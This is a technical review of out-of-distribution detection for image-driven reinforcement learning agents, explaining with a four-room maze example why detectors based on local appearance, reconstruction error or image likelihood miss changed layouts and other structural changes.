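# Detecting changed layouts and other structural changes in vision-based reinforcement learning

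## How an image-driven agent is trained and monitored

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. A vision-based agent chooses its actions from images, such as the frames of a robot's camera or a video game. It trains in a limited range of environments and may later encounter one where the same walls, doors and objects are arranged differently. For example, a doorway may have moved, a crate may block a corridor, or a tool may lie on another shelf. These structural changes differ from changes in appearance, such as dimmer light or new wallpaper, which do not alter where any route leads.

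A detector is a program that runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when the environment no longer resembles the one from training. Many detectors compare local image features, such as colour and texture, with the training data, so they can miss a rearrangement that leaves those features unchanged. Others use the relative positions of objects, the results of actions, the connections between places, or the agent's internal signals. Much of the evidence on these other detectors comes from inspecting factory products, detecting altered physics in simulators, and recognising when a robot is about to fail at a task, rather than from detecting changed layouts.

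### States, actions and images

The state of the environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. In a maze, the state consists of the agent's position and heading, the goal's location, and the layout of walls and doorways. The agent takes an action, such as turning left or moving one step forward. A transition function then gives the next state or, if the outcome is random, the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent's task is to maximize the long-run total. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out these standard definitions. It also describes the main complication for a camera-driven agent, which is that the agent never receives the state itself.

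What it receives is an observation, here an image. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, describes the step from state to image with an observation function. With *s* for the hidden state, it reads

*o*ₜ = *O*(*s*ₜ, *ε*ₜ)

where *o*ₜ is the image at step *t*, *O* is the process that turns a situation into a picture (the camera, or the drawing routine of a game), and *ε*ₜ is random noise in the sensor. Information drops out on the way. A camera shows only what lies in front of it, and two different states can produce the same image. Murphy's example is a picture with a door in it, which could come from many places in a maze, each of which may call for a different action. The name for this condition is partial observability.

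The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it as a mapping from states to the probability of taking each available action, but a vision-based agent receives images instead of states. The agent needs memory to act differently in locations that look the same. If it uses only the latest image, it performs the same action in all of them, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach" for a robot in an office building full of similar corridors.

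Their smallest example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look exactly alike. A step east works nine times in ten and otherwise moves the agent west; a step into the end of the row leaves it in place. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three plain squares. After it steps east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another such step they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The image was the same throughout, so the agent learned about its position by combining its actions and the absence of the goal with a map of where actions lead. The estimate is only as accurate as that map. Exact calculations like this are infeasible for most realistic problems, so practical agents usually keep a learned internal state instead and update it with every action and image.

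Training adjusts the policy over many episodes, each of which runs from a starting position to the goal or to a time limit. Whether a changed layout is unfamiliar to the agent depends partly on whether those episodes share one environment. Murphy describes video games that generate a new level at random for each episode, so the agent has to handle many related environments. A maze with a moved doorway may be just another level to an agent trained this way. If the agent has only practised in a single maze, the same change is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it does not come from the distribution of situations in the training data.

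### Encoders and world models

An image is a long list of numbers. A colour frame in Miniworld, a library of simple 3D environments (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023, *Minigrid & Miniworld*), measures 80 by 60 pixels and so contains 14,400 values. Most agents pass the image through an encoder, a neural network that compresses it into a shorter list of numbers called features. Murphy's example encoder takes in 150,528 values and puts out roughly a thousand. Designers can train the encoder together with the rest of the agent or use one already trained on a large image collection, and according to Murphy either choice can perform better. The features keep the information that the encoder's training rewarded and may lose the rest. If the encoder has discarded the position of a doorway, a detector that works only on the features cannot recover it.

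A world model is a learned model that predicts the next observation, or its internal code, from the current one and an action. Agents use such models to plan ahead or to practise on imagined episodes. Murphy describes the Dreamer series of agents through its fourth version. The earlier versions keep a running summary of the past and use it to predict the code of the next image before that image arrives. The encoder then computes a code from the real image, and training penalises the gap between the two codes. After training, the same gap can measure surprise, the mismatch between prediction and observation. The size of the gap does not reliably show whether anything important has changed. Murphy points out that a model of limited capacity may learn to predict the background, which fills most of the pixels, at the expense of small moving objects that matter far more for control.

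### Scores, thresholds and delays

Nearly every detector computes a score from the observations, which should be higher when the environment has changed, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to set the threshold without examples of the change. The method keeps a running total. At each step, it adds the current score minus the average score in the unchanged environment, and resets the total to zero if it would become negative. It records the highest total in each of a set of held-out episodes from training, then sets the threshold so that only 1 per cent of these highest totals exceed it.

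An invented example illustrates the usual measures. Suppose a detector gives each episode one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Five episodes in the unchanged environment score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four in a changed environment score 4, 6, 7 and 9. With a threshold of 5.5, the detector raises an alarm on one of the five unchanged episodes, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, and catches three of the four changed episodes. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only one changed episode.

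AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen changed case scores above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 4 changed and 5 unchanged episodes, which make 20 pairs. The changed episode with score 4 is above three of the unchanged ones, those with 6 and 7 are above four each, and the one with 9 is above all five. The changed episode therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

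Detection delay is the number of steps between the change and the alarm. If the three alarms at threshold 5.5 come after 5, 7 and 12 steps, the mean delay is 8, but this ignores the episode that the detector missed. Nasvytis and colleagues count a miss as the full length of the episode, so if episodes last 100 steps, the mean delay rises to 31.

AUROC on its own gives little idea of whether an alarm would arrive in time. One detector that Nasvytis and colleagues tested compares a learned model's predictions with what actually happens. They ran it on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and steering a jointed arm. When the agent's actions were severely disturbed, the detector's AUROC was 0.94 on the cart and 0.95 on the arm. With the running total and threshold added, the alarm came after 1.7 steps on the cart and 196.6 on the arm, where a value of about 200 means that no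 alarm came at all. In both tasks the detector receives short lists of state values rather than images, and neither task has a layout to change.

The meaning of a false-alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per episode or per step. A rate of one per cent per episode is tolerable for many purposes, but one per cent per step would produce at least one false alarm in about 63 per cent of 100-step episodes if the steps were independent.

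### The four-room example

Four-room mazes have been a test bed in reinforcement learning for decades, and *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) still includes the "classic" one among its tasks. The usual version has a gap in each of the four inner walls, but the example here has only three doorways. Its rooms are identical squares, with A and B side by side above C and D. Doorways join A to B, B to D and C to D, while an unbroken wall separates A from C. The agent starts in A, and the goal is a green square on the floor of D. During training the agent wanders through all four rooms and eventually settles on the route A–B–D.

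Then the maze changes. A wall closes the doorway between B and D, and an identical doorway opens between A and C.

```
Training maze        Changed maze

+-----+-----+        +-----+-----+
|     |     |        |     |     |
|  A     B  |        |  A     B  |
|     |     |        |     |     |
+-----+-- --+        +-- --+-----+
|     |     |        |     |     |
|  C     D  |        |  C     D  |
|     |     |        |     |     |
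+-----+-----+        +-----+-----+
```

The maze still has three doorways and one unbroken inner wall. The learned route now ends at a wall in B, and a route of the same length, A–C–D, is open. The example uses three doorways instead of the usual four so that each maze has exactly one route from A to D. With four doorways there would be two routes, and an agent might already know the detour.

The effects of actions differ only at the two altered walls. In the middle of B's lower wall, a step forward no longer takes the agent into D but leaves it in place. In the middle of A's lower wall, where a step forward used to have no effect, it now takes the agent into C. The same changes apply to an agent coming from D or C. Walls and doorways look the same as before, so the observation function *O* is unchanged, and only the layout, which is part of the hidden state, is different.

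The changed plan is the old plan rotated 180 degrees, with the start and goal left in place. If an agent receives the whole plan as its image, the first frame shows the difference, but many agents see only part of the maze at a time. In the grid version of the standard maze, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms* page, the default observation covers only seven by seven tiles and encodes the object on each tile, its colour and whether a door is open. The 3D version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *FourRooms* page, gives the agent an ordinary colour picture of what lies ahead and allows three actions: turn left, turn right and move forward. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used both versions in a small study with ten human players, who also had only a partial view.

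The change is much harder to detect from the agent's first-person view. The changed maze is the training maze rotated by 180 degrees. If the doorways are centered in their walls and the lighting is even, every view in the changed maze exactly matches a view from somewhere in the training maze, ignoring the green square. Room A now has two doorways and looks like the old room D. Room B now has only one and looks like the old room C.

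An agent following its learned route leaves A through the doorway to B. Its camera misses the new opening in A's lower wall unless it happens to point that way. In B, the agent turns right, towards where the doorway to D used to be, and the next image shows a plain wall. The agent saw many plain walls in training, but never one after walking from A into B and turning right.

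## The difference between a change in appearance and a change in structure

The closed doorway between B and D is a structural change, and new wallpaper in B would be an appearance change. Other changes are harder to classify. Moving the camera changes the whole image but not the maze. A new maze from the generator used in training is new to the agent, but the environment has arguably not changed.

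### Exact definitions

Four parts of an environment determine what an agent observes and the rewards it receives: the distribution of starting states *μ*, the transition function *P*, the reward function *R* and the observation function *O*. An appearance change alters only *O*. A structural change alters how the environment is initially configured (*μ*) or what actions do (*P*), but not *O*. A change in the reward function alone is neither an appearance change nor a structural change.

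Nasvytis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call a change a sensory anomaly if it affects what the agent observes but not the dynamics, and a semantic anomaly if it alters the transition function. They add that a sensory anomaly can make an environment partially observable. Thick fog in the maze, for example, would leave every route open but make it harder for the agent to work out where it is.

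A layout can belong to either *μ* or *P*, depending on what the state includes. Suppose the state of the four-room maze is only the agent's position and heading. From the middle of B's lower wall, a step forward leads into D with probability 1 in the training maze and 0 in the changed one, so *P* has changed. If the state also includes a list of the walls, the rule "a step forward succeeds unless a wall is in the way" holds in both mazes, so *P* is the same. Instead, *μ* has changed, from putting all its probability on one list of walls to putting it all on another. Both descriptions predict the same images for the same actions, so no observation can be evidence for one over the other.

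Wall colour raises a similar problem. A game engine stores the colour of a wall along with its position, so in a complete description of the state, new wallpaper also changes *μ*. Splitting the state into two parts, *s* = (*x*, *v*), helps keep the two definitions apart. *x* contains everything that affects where actions lead or what reward they give, and *v* contains what affects only the picture. *v* is then treated as a setting of the observation function, which turns a configuration *x* into an image. New values of *v* are appearance changes, and new arrangements in *x* are structural changes. Both often occur together, since a different building usually has different corridors and different carpets.

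A structural change need not involve the layout. Stronger gravity, for example, meets the definition because it changes what actions lead to, even though everything stays where it was. A detector that recognises altered gravity has therefore passed a test of structural change, but it has not been tested on changed layouts.

### Familiar patches in a new arrangement

A structural change preserves local appearance if it changes how small image patches are arranged but not their overall distribution. This distribution is taken over all the patches together, ignoring which image and position each came from.

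The wall across the middle of the four-room plan gives a small example. If each room is three tiles wide, the wall is a row of nine tiles, including the outer walls and the junction in the centre. With W for wall and G for a gap, the two rows are:

```
Training maze   W W W W W W G W W
Changed maze    W W G W W W W W W
```

Both rows have eight wall tiles and one gap. A window three tiles wide, moved along either row, shows the same seven strips: four of solid wall and one each with the gap on the left, in the middle and on the right. A window four tiles wide shows a difference, because only the training row has a strip with the gap at its right end and only the changed row has one with the gap at its left end. Whether a change preserves local appearance therefore depends on the patch size. If the patch covers the whole plan, any visible rearrangement changes it.

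The agent's behaviour can change how often each image patch appears, even when every patch is familiar. For example, an agent that keeps pushing against the closed doorway in B collects many more images of plain wall than it did in training. A fair test of whether a change preserves local appearance therefore has to compare images from the same set of viewpoints.

### Where the difference becomes visible

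A program that reads only images and actions can tell the two mazes apart only if some sequence of actions gives a different distribution of image sequences in each. So although people sometimes say that a structural change leaves the pixels intact, a detectable one must alter some observations. There are three cases.

Sometimes a single frame shows a new arrangement of familiar parts, as an overhead plan of the four rooms does. At other times every frame is familiar and only their order is new, as when the first-person agent meets the plain wall in B.

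In the remaining case, the agent has not yet reached the change. While it stands in A and looks towards B, everything it has observed matches the training maze. Any score computed from these observations has the same distribution in both mazes, so its AUROC is 0.5. The same altered doorway can fall under a different case once the agent moves.

Some agents never encounter the change. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested agents in a grid world where lava becomes safe to walk on, which opens a shorter route to the goal. An agent that has learned to avoid lava collects no evidence that it is now safe. The agents used different exploration algorithms, the rules that make them try unfamiliar actions, and only some found the shortcut.

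### Where published taxonomies put a changed layout

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify changes by the part of a single interaction step that differs. They write the joint probability of the state *s*, observation *o*, action *a*, next state *s*′ and reward *r* as a product:

*p*(*s*, *o*, *a*, *s*′, *r*) = *p*(*s*) · *p*(*o* | *s*) · *p*(*a* | *s*, *o*) · *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *p*(*r* | *s*, *a*, *s*′)

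From left to right, the factors are the initial state, the observation mechanism, the policy's implementation, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. The initial state is a separate component only at reset, because every later state comes from the previous transition. The policy component covers changes in how the agent's computer runs the policy, such as lower numerical precision, but not changes from ordinary learning.

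A shift requires a change in the process that generates at least one of these factors. Obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule produce constantly changing images but no shift. If they start to move two cells at a time, the transition dynamics have shifted. The taxonomy also classifies shifts by whether they occur between training and use, during continued learning, or both.

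Wibowo and colleagues count a layout that stays fixed after reset as part of the initial state, along with static colours and textures. They assign light that moves during an episode to the transition dynamics, and the camera's position to the observation mechanism. This is a consistent way to describe a simulator, which sets both the walls and their colours when an episode begins, but it puts a moved doorway and new wallpaper in the same component. When they sorted eleven earlier studies, they placed different maze layouts, relocated hazards and different background colours all under the initial state.

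Their reanalysis of RL-ViGen, a benchmark that tests image-trained agents under unfamiliar visual conditions, shows how widely changes within this component can differ. In its driving tasks, agents trained on highways faced new weather and lighting in one test and roads with roundabouts, narrow sections and tunnels in another. The taxonomy counts both as changes to the initial state. An agent trained with a method called SRM lost 3 per cent of its training return in the easiest weather setting, 51 per cent in the hardest and 86 per cent on the new roads. One trained with SVEA exceeded its training return by 8 per cent in the easiest weather but lost 96 per cent on the new roads. Of the seven methods, only DrQ lost less than 80 per cent on those roads. It lost 58 per cent, but its training return was less than half that of five of the others.

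These percentages are approximate, because Wibowo and colleagues read the training returns off published graphs. The driving tasks also do not isolate layout, since a tunnel differs from an open highway in both appearance and where it leads. They measure how well the agents drove and do not test a detector.

A second taxonomy from the same year mixes appearance and arrangement more openly. In *RobustRLlib*, a library of methods for making agents robust, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort changes into six sources: dynamics, observations, actions, rewards, latency and semantics. Their "semantic shift" covers changes in camera position, lighting, colour and blur, as well as relocated goals and objects. They acknowledge that the visual changes act mainly through the observation function, while a relocated object may also alter transitions and rewards.

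The tests under this label have little in common. In one, a robot policy with three cameras had to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur cut its performance to a third of normal, although it altered the images by only 13 per cent. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance. In another test, a simulated arm had to push an object to a target, and moving the target by 0.25 metres lowered the score by about a quarter. That policy received 23 numbers describing the state instead of images. Chen and colleagues also use two maze tasks, in which they vary motor strength, friction and disturbances to the agent's actions but leave the walls where they are.

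*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, by Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, lists seven hazards for an automated vehicle in a warehouse, such as nearby workers, noisy sensors and a changed layout. It assigns each hazard to one or two of five parts of the environment: states, actions, transitions, rewards and starting states. The changed layout is assigned to only one part, but this reflects a choice about how to describe the warehouse, since the walls can belong to the starting state or to the transitions. This five-part model has no separate observation function, so it cannot distinguish a layout that has changed from one that only looks different.

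Applying three of these sets of definitions to the same changes gives the following results.

| Change | Appearance or structure | Nasvytis and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wall colour between episodes | Appearance | Sensory | Initial state | Semantic |
| Light that moves during an episode | Appearance | Sensory | Transition dynamics | Semantic |
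| Different camera position | Appearance | Sensory | Observation mechanism | Semantic |
| Crate in a corridor, placed there between episodes | Structure | Semantic | Initial state | Semantic |
| Stronger gravity | Structure | Semantic | Transition dynamics | Dynamics |

Chen and colleagues count a change of colour as "semantic", but Nasvytis and colleagues do not. The meaning of "structural" also varies between fields. In industrial inspection, where cameras check products for faults, a structural anomaly is a local defect such as a scratch or a dent. A wrong arrangement of intact parts is called a logical anomaly, so detectors for logical anomalies, rather than structural ones, are relevant to a moved doorway.

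Classifying a change also differs from detecting it. Wibowo and colleagues apply their components to experiments in which the researcher made the change and knows its source. They leave open how to identify the source from the agent's data alone.

### Difficult cases

Moving the camera is a change in appearance, even though it may shift everything in the image, because the maze stays the same and only the observation function differs. It can still greatly reduce an agent's success rate. In RL-ViGen's tasks with a simulated robot hand, the method PIE-G succeeded about 86 per cent of the time in training, 60 per cent after a large change of colour and 16 per cent after a large change of camera view. By contrast, the method VRL3 succeeded 61 per cent of the time after a small change of camera view and never after a change of colour.

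An image can be rearranged without any change in the layout of the environment. In a grid world built by Wibowo and colleagues, the agent sees a small square of cells around itself. After 250 episodes, they shifted this view by one cell in both directions, and the cells that left one edge re-entered at the opposite edge. The view still contained the same cells, and no obstacle had moved. An agent trained with DQN, a standard learning algorithm, had succeeded in 96 per cent of the last 50 episodes before the shift. It averaged 44 per cent over the next 150 episodes, although it continued to learn. A detector that responds to any new arrangement within the image would also raise an alarm here, even though the change was in the camera and not the layout.

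A mirrored maze and a mirrored camera can produce the same still images, but they are different kinds of change. Suppose the four-room maze, the start and the goal are all reversed from left to right. The agent now starts at the upper right, walks west and finds the second doorway on its left instead of its right. This is a structural change because the layout of the rooms has changed while the camera works as before. Mirroring the camera in the original maze is an appearance change. The agent can tell the two apart by turning left. The scene then slides to the right across the image in the mirrored maze, as it did in training, but to the left with a mirrored camera.

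An appearance change and a structural change can also cancel out in the images. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7 and sees correctly which side it is on. The probability of starting on the left then falls to 0.3, and the camera becomes mirrored. The agent still sees "left" with probability 0.7, but now when it is on the right. The distribution of first images stays the same, so only the effects of the agent's movements can reveal the changes.

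Whether moving an object counts as a structural change depends on what the object does. A crate moved into a corridor blocks a route, so its position belongs to *x* and the change is structural. A poster moved to another wall affects no route or reward, so by the definitions above its position belongs to *v* and the change is one of appearance. This distinction concerns the environment and does not predict how the agent will behave. An agent that learned to turn right at the poster may fail when the poster moves.

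The best-known test with a changed rule is *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which adds sudden changes to Minigrid, the grid-world library that also contains the four-room maze. In one, a yellow key stops opening a door and a blue key starts to open it. This change is structural because the keys and the door look the same but using a key has a different result. Balloch notes that the agent has to experience the change to become aware of it. An agent that carries the yellow key to the door sees only familiar images until it tries the key and the door stays shut.

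This case also shows that the definitions depend heavily on how the state is described. If someone repainted the two keys instead of changing the rule, so that the one that always worked was now blue and the other yellow, this would be an appearance change by the definitions. But if the keys lie in random positions, the agent's experience is the same as in NovGrid's version, where the blue key works and the yellow one does not. No detector could then tell the two changes apart, and the agent has to learn the same thing in both cases.

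Balloch and colleagues classify changes, which they call novelties, in three ways. First, a novelty concerns either objects or the agent's actions. Second, it involves either a property of one thing, such as whether a door is locked, or a relation between things, such as which key fits which door. Third, a barrier novelty makes the best solutions longer, a shortcut novelty makes them shorter, and a delta novelty leaves them the same length. The four-room change is a delta novelty because A–C–D is as long as A–B–D. It counts as one even though an agent that keeps to A–B–D fails, because the third classification depends on the best available solution, not the one the agent has learned.

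NovGrid introduces a change by switching to a different grid-building function at a chosen episode. A researcher could use this to move a doorway, but none of NovGrid's eleven ready-made novelties does so. The closest one moves the goal. Images and actions keep the same format, so the policy continues to run without an error.

A new maze from the training generator is the most disputable case. Suppose each training episode uses a new maze, and the generator picks at random which of the four inner walls has no doorway. The training maze and the changed maze of the running example would each appear in a quarter of the episodes. After ten episodes, the agent would still have a 6 per cent chance (0.75¹⁰) of never having encountered the changed maze. If it encountered that maze later, the layout would be new to it, but the process that generates layouts would not have changed, so no shift would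 have occurred under the rule of Wibowo and colleagues.

One can object that the agent learned from ten particular mazes and not from the generator. If those ten are the training distribution, any other maze is out-of-distribution. The same ambiguity arises in a study that Wibowo and colleagues include in their survey, in which an RL² agent trained on mazes of 5 by 5 cells and was then tested on unseen mazes of the same size and larger ones of 9 by 9. Wibowo and colleagues record the whole test as a shift in the initial state. The larger mazes clearly require a different generator, but the unseen small ones count as a shift only if the training mazes define the distribution.

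The choice affects what counts as a false alarm. A detector that raises an alarm at every new maze is useless if the agent handles new mazes well, even though each alarm correctly reports an unseen layout. The same alarms may be valuable if the agent has memorised the routes through its ten training mazes. A doorway that moves in the middle of an episode is a change in the transitions under either choice, even if the agent knows both layouts well, because the generator only ever chose a layout at the start of an episode.

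## Why detectors based on appearance miss a changed layout

Every piece of wall and floor in the changed four-room maze looks as it did in training, so a detector that checks only how the pieces look should give the changed maze the same score as the original. This can be proved for the simplest detectors, but for others it holds only approximately or fails, depending on which features they compute and how varied the training images were.

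### The argument and its proof

Suppose a detector cuts an image into *n* patches and computes a feature for each one, such as its average colour. Call the features *φ*₁ to *φ*ₙ. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The score depends only on the collection of features in the image, not on where each patch lies.
2. The change leaves that collection the same.
3. The score therefore has the same distribution before and after the change, and its AUROC is 0.5.

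The score is *S* = *g*({*φ*₁, …, *φ*ₙ}), where the collection is unordered but keeps count of repeats, and *g* can be any function, including a large neural network. If the collection has the same distribution in both environments, so does the score. A score drawn from one environment is then as likely to be higher than a score drawn from the other as it is to be lower. Because AUROC counts a tie as half, it is exactly 0.5. At any threshold, the detector flags changed and unchanged cases at the same rate. A better *g* cannot help, because its input no longer contains the positions.

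The second premise is about the collection of patches in each image, so it is not enough for the patches to match when pooled over many images. Suppose two training images each show one doorway, and after the change one image shows two doorways and the other shows none. The pooled patches are the same, but a detector that scores each image separately could still give the image with two doorways an unusual score.

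A colour histogram ignores position. For each colour *c*, it records the share of pixels that have that colour:

*h*(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*x*ᵢ = *c*]

where *x*ᵢ is the colour of pixel *i*, and the bracket is 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. Moving the pixels around only reorders the terms of the sum. The same is true of the average patch feature, (1/*n*) Σᵢ *φ*ᵢ, which many image networks compute as one of their last steps.

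### Histograms and averaged patches in the four-room example

With rooms three tiles wide, the plan of the maze is a square of 81 tiles. If the goal is in the lower right corner of D and the agent is not drawn, both plans have 42 wall tiles, 38 plain floor tiles and one green goal tile, so their colour histograms are identical.

Sliding a window of two by two tiles over the plan gives 64 patches. The old and new layouts contain the same 64 patches in different places, so the average of any feature computed on patches of this size stays the same. Closing the doorway in B's lower wall removes one patch with the gap on the left and one with the gap on the right, and leaves two patches of solid wall in their place. Opening the doorway in A's lower wall does the reverse. The same changes occur on the other side of each wall, in D and C.

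A window of three by three tiles is wide enough to take in both a doorway and the wall at the side of the room. Of its 49 patches, 41 match and eight do not. Here is one from each plan, with # for wall and a dot for floor:

```
Only in the training plan     Only in the changed plan

        . . #                         . . .
        . . #                         . . #
        . # #                         . # #
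```

The left patch is the lower right corner of B, where the doorway to D is next to the solid outer wall. The right patch is the same corner of A, where the new doorway to C is next to an inner wall with its own doorway. More generally, if the rooms are *w* tiles wide, with *w* odd and the doorways centred, all patches up to (*w* + 1)/2 tiles wide match, but a patch one tile wider can show a difference.

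Even then, the score may not change. If the feature is the number of wall tiles in a patch, its average over the 49 patches is the same in both plans, because each altered tile lies in nine patches. A detector needs a feature that responds to the combination of doorway and side wall. Deep networks often have such features, because units in their later layers can respond to large parts of the image.

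These simple statistics can still do well on standard tests. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses only a mean over each episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. It matched or beat more elaborate detectors on the usual reinforcement-learning tests with about 600 times less computation. The paper concludes that many kinds of anomaly affect a few simple statistics. In the first-person maze, however, the change is in the order of the images, and an average over an episode does not depend on order.

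Tests for image-based agents have often used changes that alter the patches themselves. The only task with images in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is the video game Pong, which they altered with noise, blur and coarser pixels. A high score on this benchmark would not show that a detector can recognise a moved doorway. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) reports that the size of a colour change does not reliably show which changes harm an agent.

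### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder uses one network, the encoder, to compress an image into a short code and another, the decoder, to rebuild the image from that code. Training on familiar images reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images. The detector score is usually the mean squared difference over all pixels, on the assumption that the autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

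Whether this score ignores position depends on how the network encodes the image. If the network encodes and rebuilds each patch separately, the total error is the sum of the patch errors, so the proof applies exactly. Such a network rebuilds a new arrangement of familiar patches just as well as the old one.

At the other extreme, the code might be so restricted that the decoder always draws the training plan. It would then get two tiles of the changed maze wrong, drawing a wall at the new doorway and a doorway at the old one. If walls have brightness 1 and floor 0, the total squared error is 2. Dimming all 42 wall tiles by 22 per cent gives about the same error (42 × 0.22² ≈ 2.03), so this autoencoder's score rises when the doorway moves but cannot distinguish that change from slightly weaker lighting. Practical autoencoders lie between these extremes, and those that handle varied images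 well are likely to rebuild new combinations of familiar parts well too.

### Likelihood under a generative model

One kind of detector uses a generative model to learn a probability density over images, and raises an alarm when an image has low density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this is the best possible detector if unfamiliar images are spread evenly over the space of all inputs. Images of a rearranged maze are far from evenly spread, because they resemble the training images much more than random inputs do.

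Much of the evidence comes from normalizing flows, which compute the density exactly. A flow turns an image *x* into a code *z* of the same size through a series of reversible steps. Its log-density is

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det(∂*z*/∂*x*)|

The first term is the density of the code under a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and the second accounts for how much the steps stretch or compress the space around *x*.

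Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN images averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so Glow assigned the unfamiliar SVHN images a higher density, by about 3,300 bits per image on average.

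The same reversal occurred when models were trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and it also occurred in two other kinds of generative model. However, it did not occur in both directions, since a flow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. The stretching term seemed to be responsible at first, but the reversal also occurred in flows where that term is the same for every image.

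*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traced the problem to how a flow's steps work. Each step hides some of the pixels and predicts them from the rest, and the density is high when the predictions are accurate. If the hidden pixels form a checkerboard, the easiest way to predict each one is to copy its neighbours' colour. A flow trained on clothing could do this equally well on digits.

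When they hid the top or bottom half of the image instead, the flow learned another shortcut, in which the first step stored information about the top half in the bottom half and the second step read it back. Restricting the networks inside each step improved detection, as did training the flow on features from an image-recognition network instead of pixels. In the maze, copying neighbouring pixels predicts the middle of a wall or floor equally well wherever the doorways are.

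*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to measuring how much such scores depend on local detail. Densities from small flows trained on patches of eight by eight pixels had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those from flows trained on whole images. A simple score based on how much each pixel differs from the average of its neighbours had a correlation above 0.83.

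They also used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, to combine the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The amplitudes are the strengths of the waves, and the phases describe how the waves line up, which largely determines where edges appear. A combined image looks like the one that supplied the phases, but its density had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the other.

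This matters for the four-room example because rotating an image by 180 degrees leaves its Fourier amplitudes unchanged. Apart from the green square, the changed plan is the original rotated by 180 degrees, so a density that depended only on the amplitudes would be the same for both plans. The densities of real flows follow the amplitudes only approximately, and Schirrmeister and colleagues tested photographs, not mazes.

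The SVHN result does not meet the argument's premises, although it is often the first evidence people cite for it. House-number images are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs, so their patches differ, and the AUROC in Schirrmeister and colleagues' version of the test was 0.09, far below chance (0.5) rather than at it. CIFAR-100 is a closer comparison because its photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different things, and its AUROC was 0.52. Dividing the density from a model of CIFAR-10 by the density from a model of images in general raised the AUROC to 0.94 for SVHN but only to 0.67 for CIFAR-100. Removing what all images have in common helps much less when the two collections have similar local detail.

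In the first-person maze, the agent in B now faces a plain wall where there used to be a doorway. The view of the wall is very smooth, and density models of this kind give smooth images higher likelihood, so they may score it as more normal than the view of the doorway.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the reversal but have not agreed on its cause. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that a region can have high density but contain almost no probability if it is extremely thin. This would explain why the models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high density. Their detector therefore combines density with an estimate of the number of directions in which an image can vary locally.

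Another line of work concerns entropy, a measure of how varied a collection of images is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem for the average difference in log-density between training images *P* and unfamiliar images *Q* under a model *M*:

E_P[log *M*] − E_Q[log *M*] = KL(*Q*‖*M*) − KL(*P*‖*M*) + H(*Q*) − H(*P*)

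KL measures how badly the model fits a collection of images, and H is entropy. If the unfamiliar images are much less varied, the entropy terms can make the difference negative even when the model fits the training images well. Kim and Yoon showed how strong this effect is by adding noise to only the SVHN images. AUROC approached 1 when the noise's standard deviation was above about 0.01. Their method adds more noise to images whose features are less similar to those from training, and it worked about as well when they replaced each image entirely with noise of the strength set by its features. The density was therefore measuring the noise, and any information about content came from the features.

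Rotating every training plan by 180 degrees does not change how varied the plans are, so the entropy terms cancel for the changed maze and only the two KL terms remain. A model that had learned the training layout would fit the changed plans worse and assign them lower density, whereas one that had learned only local detail would fit both sets equally well. *Resultant* (2024) makes the related point that image complexity cannot explain failures when both collections are equally complex, and it calls the fundamental causes unresolved.

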